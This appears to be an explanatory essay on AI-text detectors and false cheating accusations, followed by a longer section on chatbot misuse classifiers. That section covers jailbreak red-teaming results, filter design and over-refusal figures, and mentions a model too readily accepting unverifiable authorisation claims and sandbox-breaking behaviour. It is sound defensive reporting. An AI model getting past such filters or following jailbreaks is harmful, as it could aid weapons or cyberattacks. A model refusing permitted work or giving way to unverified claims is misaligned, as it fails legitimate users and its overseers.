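| AI if a model has rewritten any of the prose | AI |
| AI if at least half of the words came from a model | AI |
| AI if at least 70% of the words came from a model | Human |
| AI if a model supplied the ideas | Human |
| AI if the writer asked for more than language polishing | Human |

People may agree on what a student and a chatbot each did to a text but disagree on whether it counts as AI-written, and a better detector can't settle that question. Desai and colleagues count any human text that has been through a language model as AI prose, even in a collection whose lightest edits changed a median of 2% of the words. The detector Pangram applies its label "AI-assisted" only above a certain amount of editing. Because these definitions conflict, the researchers did not score Pangram on these texts.

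Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, measured how much the rule matters. They had 99 people write 362 texts in an editor that recorded every change, every request to a language model and every reply. About a quarter of the texts involved no AI. Overall, models had written about half of the words, and the average text switched between human and AI passages 23 times. The researchers then calculated F1 scores for the same detectors on these texts under different rules.

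| What counts as AI | GPTZero: F1, false positives | Pangram: F1, false positives |
|---|---|---|
| A text with at least half its words from a model | 0.91, 11.5% | 0.93, 15.5% |
| A sentence with at least half its words from a model | 0.87, 18.1% | 0.85, 33.5% |
| Such a sentence, if it answers the question or makes a key point | 0.45, 50.0% | 0.44, 56.1% |
| Such a sentence, if the writer asked for more than polishing | 0.26, 54.3% | 0.25, 60.1% |

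Many of the false positives in the top row may be texts in which a model wrote, say, 40% of the words. Dycke and colleagues also counted a "mixed" verdict as AI, which raises the false-positive rates. The free detectors did much worse, and seven of the eight flagged at least 95% of the texts that counted as human under the first rule. In the lower rows, the commercial detectors fail because they detect traces of AI wording, while the rules concern what the writer used the AI for.

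*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* reports that Pangram flagged 64–80% of human-written abstracts after light AI editing, and GPTZero flagged 38–49%. These flags would be correct at a university that bans all AI use, but they would be false accusations at one that allows language polishing.

Instead of giving a text a single label, a detector can report separately who wrote the prose and who supplied the ideas. Desai and colleagues asked models to make both judgements. When an AI had written up a person's ideas, Claude Fable 5.2 identified the source of the ideas correctly in 99% of cases. Most models were less accurate when a person had written up a model's ideas, and accuracy among the leading commercial models ranged from 30% to 98%.

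Another response is to add a third category. *SnapJudge* (2026) presents a detector that sorts scientific text into human, AI-polished and AI-generated writing. In a test on peer reviews, it classified 90–100% of the model-written reviews as AI-generated, but at most 3% of the human reviews that a model had polished. Its public demonstration groups polished text with human text, which in effect treats polishing as allowed.

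Detectors are also unreliable at the boundaries of a middle category such as "mixed". *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) tested whether a detector could still recognise a human-written first draft after AI had edited it. The detector's AUROC was 93.5% for unedited drafts and 77.7% for the most heavily edited ones. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), GPTZero and Pangram rarely gave a plain "AI" verdict on college application essays from before ChatGPT. When the researchers also counted "mixed" and less confident verdicts, GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold. Applicants submit several essays, so their risk of at least one false flag is higher still.

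### Accusations and appeals

The Independent's *What happens when students are falsely accused of cheating using AI?* reports a poll in which 43% of American teachers of sixth to twelfth grade said they had used AI detectors in the 2024–25 school year. Chambers and Kelley cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said that someone had falsely accused them of using AI for an assignment. Twice as many Black teenagers as white or Latino ones reported this. These are the teenagers' own accounts, so some accusations may have been true, and some may have come from a teacher's impression rather than a detector.

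Marley Stevens, a student at the University of North Georgia, received a zero for a paper in October 2023 after a detector flagged it. According to The Independent, she had used Grammarly, a writing aid that the university recommended. The university put her on academic probation, the misconduct and appeals process took six months, and she lost a scholarship because of the lower grade. The detector may have correctly identified text altered by software, depending on how much Grammarly changed.

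Other students have successfully challenged accusations of using AI. Turnitin, a plagiarism checker that also looks for AI writing, rated an essay by a student at Adelphi University in New York as 100% AI-generated, while two other detectors judged it entirely human. In January 2026 a New York court annulled the university's finding against the student and ordered it removed from the student's record, as Tan and Cheong describe in *Fuss over AI detectors in university assessments is unnecessary*. The court criticised both the basis of the university's decision and its appeal process. In October, Wallace (2026) reported in *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused* that a University of Houston-Downtown student had won an appeal against an F for allegedly AI-generated work.

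In May 2026, critics accused the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of having used AI. Desai and colleagues recount that *Granta*, which had published the story, asked Claude whether AI had written it, and that many people mocked the magazine for this. The prize's organisers later cleared the author. Desai and colleagues argue that asking Claude would have been reasonable just a few months later, since the newest models match specialised detectors.

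A plagiarism checker can show the copied passage for the student to examine, but an AI detector has no such source. The newest language models explain their verdicts with quotations, but an accused writer can only dispute the interpretation. Attack of the Fanboy's *How accurate are AI detectors in academic misconduct cases* reports that both Turnitin and Pangram advise against treating a score as sufficient proof. Turnitin also no longer shows exact scores below 20%, a form of abstention, because of false positives in that range.

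Pangram puts the false positive rate of its latest version at about one document in 24,000. Even if that holds in classrooms, a university system that checked a million honest essays a year would wrongly flag about 40. Pangram therefore advises teachers to talk to the student about how they wrote the text and to look for other evidence. Saved drafts can provide such evidence and can also show what the student asked a chatbot to do, which matters if the rules allow students to polish their writing with AI.

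## Misuse filters on AI chatbots

AI companies run classifiers on text while a chatbot is still writing it, to stop the chatbot from helping someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. A needless block wastes a user's time, while failing to block a harmful answer could at worst contribute to many deaths. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, has published detailed measurements of its filters.

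### A second program beside the chatbot

Companies train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding prompts, called jailbreaks, that get around this training. A misuse filter is a separate classifier, so a jailbreak that works on the chatbot must also get past the filter. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first published version, which has two filters. The input filter scores the user's message before the chatbot replies. The output filter scores the reply as it appears and can cut it off mid-sentence.

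The team concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which work on the vast majority of questions in a field. An untrained person who wants to make a weapon needs many detailed answers and can't tell which of them are wrong, so a single answer is of little use. The danger grows with the model's ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon.

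### From written rules to training examples

Nobody has a large collection of real conversations with weapon makers to train a filter on, so Sharma and colleagues wrote a "constitution", a list of plain-English rules for what to allow and what to block. For chemical weapons, permitted topics include high-school chemistry and common medications, and forbidden topics include how to acquire restricted chemicals.

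A language model without safety training then wrote questions and answers for every permitted and forbidden category. Other programs translated and paraphrased these examples, and another model attacked the system to produce harder ones. The researchers added harmless conversations written by contractors and trained the filters on the whole collection. Without examples from the permitted categories, a filter may learn to treat any mention of chemicals as harmful. To cover a new danger, the company edits the rules and generates new examples.

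### Scoring an unfinished answer

The output filter has to estimate, from the text so far, whether the whole answer will be harmful. After each token (a word or part of a word) it gives a probability p. In training, y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if not, and the loss is

λ · (loss for predicting the next token) + the sum, over all positions t, of loss(p at position t, y)

The first term, weighted by λ, preserves the filter's general language ability. The second counts the filter's prediction at every position, which rewards recognising a harmful answer early. If one training answer in 100 that opens with "First, put on gloves" turns out to be harmful, the best score for the filter to give at that point is 0.01. The score rises only as later words provide more evidence of harm, and the system stops the answer when the score passes the threshold.

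Checking at every token gives the filter many chances to raise a false alarm. If each harmless token had a one-in-100,000 chance of scoring high by mistake, about 1% of harmless 1,000-token answers would be blocked. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore trained one of the filters in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the successor to the 2025 paper, on scores averaged over a run of neighbouring tokens. Suppose positive scores mean "harmful", and one token scores +10 while the 15 around it score −4 each. The average is (10 − 60)/16 = −3.1, so the answer continues.

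### What the testers achieved

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version of the filters and get answers to ten forbidden questions, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got all ten answers in even half the detail an unfiltered model would give, though testers did extract some harmful information. The researchers traced one apparent success to a fault in the software that acted on the filter's output. That fault made the complete system weaker than its classifier, unlike in production cars, where the complete systems mostly resisted attacks that fool a classifier alone.

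That early version also refused a great many harmless requests. A cheaper and more lenient version refused over 95% of automated jailbreak attempts of kinds left out of its training, compared with 14% for the chatbot alone. It refused an extra 0.38% of real traffic and added 23.7% to the cost of running the chatbot. The 3,000 hours of human testing were done on the early version, not on this one.

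An attacker who finds a way past the filter can reuse it and share it, so a 5% gap can help attackers more than it would if attempts were independent. With an independent 5% chance each time, someone who needed ten answers would make about 200 attempts, and the 190 refusals would be conspicuous on one account.

In 2026 Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair of filters with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the question. "Heat it gently for two hours" could be cooking advice or part of the instructions for making something dangerous, depending on the question. The next table compares four designs. A serious break is an attack that got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered in at least half the detail an unfiltered model would give.

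| Design | Test messages | Serious breaks | Breaks per million messages | Running cost (first design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | about 150 |
| Cheap screen, then exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | about 28 |
| Final version | over 1,700 hours of testing | – | lowest of the four | under 4 |

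The drop from 18.7 to 8.8 is encouraging but rests on very few events. If the exchange classifier were no better than the old pair, chance alone would produce a result at least this good about one time in four. The comparison with the third design is also loose, because its test used different questions and rewards. Testers found four universal jailbreaks against the old pair, after 27 hours on average, and one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. Testers in the bounty programme found none against the third design, but experts working outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort. Nobody in the programme found one for the final version.

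### Why the filters became cheap

The third design passes every conversation through a small classifier and sends only the tenth that look suspicious to a larger one. The small classifier can be set to flag conversations readily, because a false alarm leads to a second check rather than a refusal. It uses about a third as much computing per conversation as the large one, so for every 100 conversations the small one uses 33 units and the large one 10. The small classifier accounts for 77% of the total because it handles every conversation.

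The final version uses a linear probe to remove nearly all of that extra compute. A chatbot computes thousands of internal numbers for each token it writes, and the probe is a linear classifier that takes these numbers as its features. Because the chatbot has already computed them, the probe adds almost no computation. The probe screens all traffic, and a second stage combines its score with that of a separate classifier. Together, the two stages use less than a fortieth of the compute of the exchange classifier alone. If the 2025 figure of 23.7% carried over, the filters would now add about 1% to the compute needed to run the chatbot.

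The final version flagged 0.05% of exchanges in a trial on real traffic, where it scored conversations without acting on them. Google has worked on the same approach. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea of starting with a check that needs little computation to a 2001 program for finding objects in pictures, whose fast first check discarded most of each image.

Anthropic's filter against cyberattacks has the same two stages. The testing firm Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests testing it on Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026. The firm reported 11 possible breaks on four tasks, but Fable never produced a complete working attack on its own, and the firm found no universal jailbreak. The test was short, given that the one universal jailbreak against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Anthropic calls defeating the filter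 "extremely difficult, though not impossible", based on tests it ran or commissioned.

### Harmless requests

Even a very accurate filter blocks mostly innocent people, because so few users are attackers. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day and 100 of them are real attempts at misuse, of which the filter catches 95. At a false positive rate of 0.38%, it also blocks about 38,000 harmless conversations, and at 0.05%, about 5,000. Even at the lower rate, fewer than 2% of the blocked conversations are real attempts, so it would be unfair to close an account over one flag.

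Anthropic limits the effect of mistaken blocks by passing blocked requests to a weaker model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 answers blocked cybersecurity requests and Claude Opus 5 answers blocked biology requests. The stronger model abstains, but a student still gets an explanation of cell division, while an attacker gets only what the older model would have given anyway.

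The blocks have nevertheless annoyed many users. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reports that when Anthropic launched the model in June, its filters acted in less than 5% of sessions on average. The rate may therefore have been up to a hundred times the 0.05% of the research trial. A session contains many exchanges, which would explain part of any gap, but the filters' categories had also grown much wider to include ordinary security work and biology research. Anthropic conceded at the time that the safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal", according to CyberScoop.

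Anthropic has since loosened its filters twice. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, it promised about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session and said the biology filter fired 85% less often on elementary biology and medical questions than it had at the June launch. Fable 5.2 then cut cybersecurity blocks by about another 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If the two cybersecurity cuts compound, about one in six of the original cybersecurity blocks remains.

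Some of that fall comes from a change of rules rather than a better classifier. Since September, anyone may ask Fable to look for weaknesses in source code, so requests once counted as forbidden now count as allowed. Anthropic says the filters in Fable 5.2 are as robust as before, but a fair comparison would need the share of attacks caught and the share of harmless requests blocked, both measured under the same rules.

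Users can see these blocks, but Fable 5 also launched with hidden limits that would have made it less effective on requests related to developing advanced AI. Users can't complain about a filter's mistakes if they don't know it has acted. Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic and withdrew them within 48 hours, according to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

### One question from two people

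A vaccine researcher may ask a chatbot how a flu virus escapes the antibodies that last year's vaccine produced, and someone who wants to make a more dangerous virus may type exactly the same question. A classifier that sees only the text must treat the two alike. The same problem arises with remote-control programs, which both technicians and fraudsters install.

A question's wording can still be evidence about the group of people who send it, though it doesn't separate the researcher from the attacker within that group. The rule that combined a car's camera and radar readings applies here too, so if attackers ask a question 50 times as often as honest users do, the odds that its sender is an attacker rise fiftyfold. Suppose 1,000 people send the question in a year and one of them means harm. The company can refuse all 1,000 or answer all 1,000. Refusing is better only if helping that one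 person does more than 999 times as much harm as turning away an honest user. Giving the attacker a fact from any textbook plainly doesn't do that much harm, since the attacker could look it up, but giving a detailed step towards a weapon may.

Anthropic makes this kind of judgement about whole categories of security work. Fable 5.1 will search for flaws in source code, the text that programmers write, but not in compiled programs, the form in which most software reaches customers. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code of their own products, while attackers often have only the compiled version. It acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons to examine compiled programs, but the filter blocks them too. The rule can also let attackers through, because much widely used software has public source code that they can download.

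Asking users to explain themselves would help little. Anyone can type "I work on vaccines", so the claim is weak evidence that it is true. Evidence about who is asking has to come from outside the conversation. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did.

### Checking the user

Anthropic therefore offers the same model in two versions. Claude Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and has the strict filters, while Claude Mythos 5.2 has looser filters for cybersecurity or the life sciences. Organisations apply for Mythos 5.2 through the Cyber Verification Program or the Life Sciences Verification Program. A verified hospital laboratory, for example, can get answers to some questions that the filters would block for the public.

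Verification is also a classifier, with applicants as its inputs. If one applicant in 1,000 is an attacker, and the check admits 90% of honest applicants and 1% of attackers, about one admitted user in 90,000 is an attacker. Rereading the question could not have reduced the proportion of attackers that far. But the check also turns away 10% of honest applicants, probably including a disproportionate number of independent researchers, students and small foreign laboratories, because they have the least paperwork to show. Attackers can also gain access through an honest organisation that has a dishonest employee or loses a password.

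Access to Anthropic's Mythos models has widened slowly. In June 2026, about 200 partners in more than 15 countries belonged to Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic first shared the models with cyber defenders. In September, Mythos 5.1 was open only to a set of US organisations, and Anthropic was discussing wider access with the US government. Customers on Anthropic's business plan can also use Mythos without joining either programme, through a product that scans their own code for flaws.

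Anthropic also looks for patterns across many requests, since a series of borderline questions can be stronger evidence of misuse than any one of them. It keeps most customers' conversations for 30 days for safety monitoring, which gives them somewhat less privacy. Anthropic is testing an arrangement with some businesses, including Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe, in which the records stay on the customer's own systems and automated monitoring runs there.

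### The pause at the end of 2026

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote that they did not yet meet the standard that more capable models require, in a passage quoted by CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The company had already delayed some launches. Existing models, including Fable 5.2, stayed on sale.

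Headlines conflated the pause on general release with a second decision from the same essay, to delay training the next model by at least six weeks. That delay is meant to improve security against theft and the model's own conduct, and is provisionally due to end in January. The pause on release depends on the filters and has no published end date. Amodei's statement doesn't quantify the standard the filters must meet, so outsiders will find it hard to tell whether they have met it.

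The reason for a rising standard is simple enough:

expected harm = number of attempts × share that get through × harm done by each success

If a new model makes each successful misuse attempt ten times as harmful, its filter must let through a tenth as many attempts as the old model's filter did to keep the risk the same. Anthropic could therefore judge its filters robust enough for general release in June and not robust enough in November without contradicting itself.

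*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others. Amodei calls the delays costly. Investors seem not to have minded, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the shares closed 15.9% higher that day.

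### What a filter is worth

Filters can be useful without being perfect. A spammer stops when disguising a message costs more than delivering it is worth, and a filter can make misuse more expensive in the same way. If a universal jailbreak takes 100 hours of skilled work at $100 an hour, it costs $10,000. This would deter many people who act on impulse or lack expertise, but hardly a government. Only the first person to find the method has to spend this much, so the company has to find and close each gap before the method spreads. Anthropic's scale for jailbreak severity therefore includes how easily others could obtain the technique, as well as how much it helps, how many tasks it works on and how much effort an attack still takes.

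Critics of over-refusal reply that the filters burden the honest majority too. In cybersecurity this can reduce safety, because defenders need the same abilities as attackers. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks argued when Fable 5 came out that a capability confined to 200 organisations "barely moves the needle for the industry", and that defenders can keep pace with attackers only when everyone can examine their own code. Opening source-code searches to all users in September answered much of this objection. It still holds for testers whom a company has hired to break into its systems, because they must apply for the blocked functions they need. The objection is weaker in biology, where an attacker needs only one success and a vaccine takes far longer to deliver than a software patch.

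The other objection is that filters protect only models that stay on a company's servers. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and run the model without a filter. In February 2025, ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition* was already discussing concerns that a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models, would supply information about biological weapons. A rival can also train its own model on a stronger one's answers, which is called distillation, and release the copy without safeguards. Anthropic says that the techniques in Fable 5.2 reduced the data such copiers collected by 90% to 99%, but this figure can cover only the copying the company detected.

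If an open model were as capable as Fable, filtering Fable would achieve little except to inconvenience its users. So far the open models trail. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to twelve months, and a filter on the leading model keeps its most dangerous abilities scarce for about that long. The delay is valuable if people use it, for example by giving verified defenders Mythos so that they can find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, says that each round of such work has left fewer and subtler bugs. The delay is less useful against a new disease, because six to twelve months is a short time to prepare hospitals and vaccine factories. In a policy paper, Anthropic asks governments to make biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out "wherever the capability originates", which concedes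 that filters on one company's chatbot are not enough.
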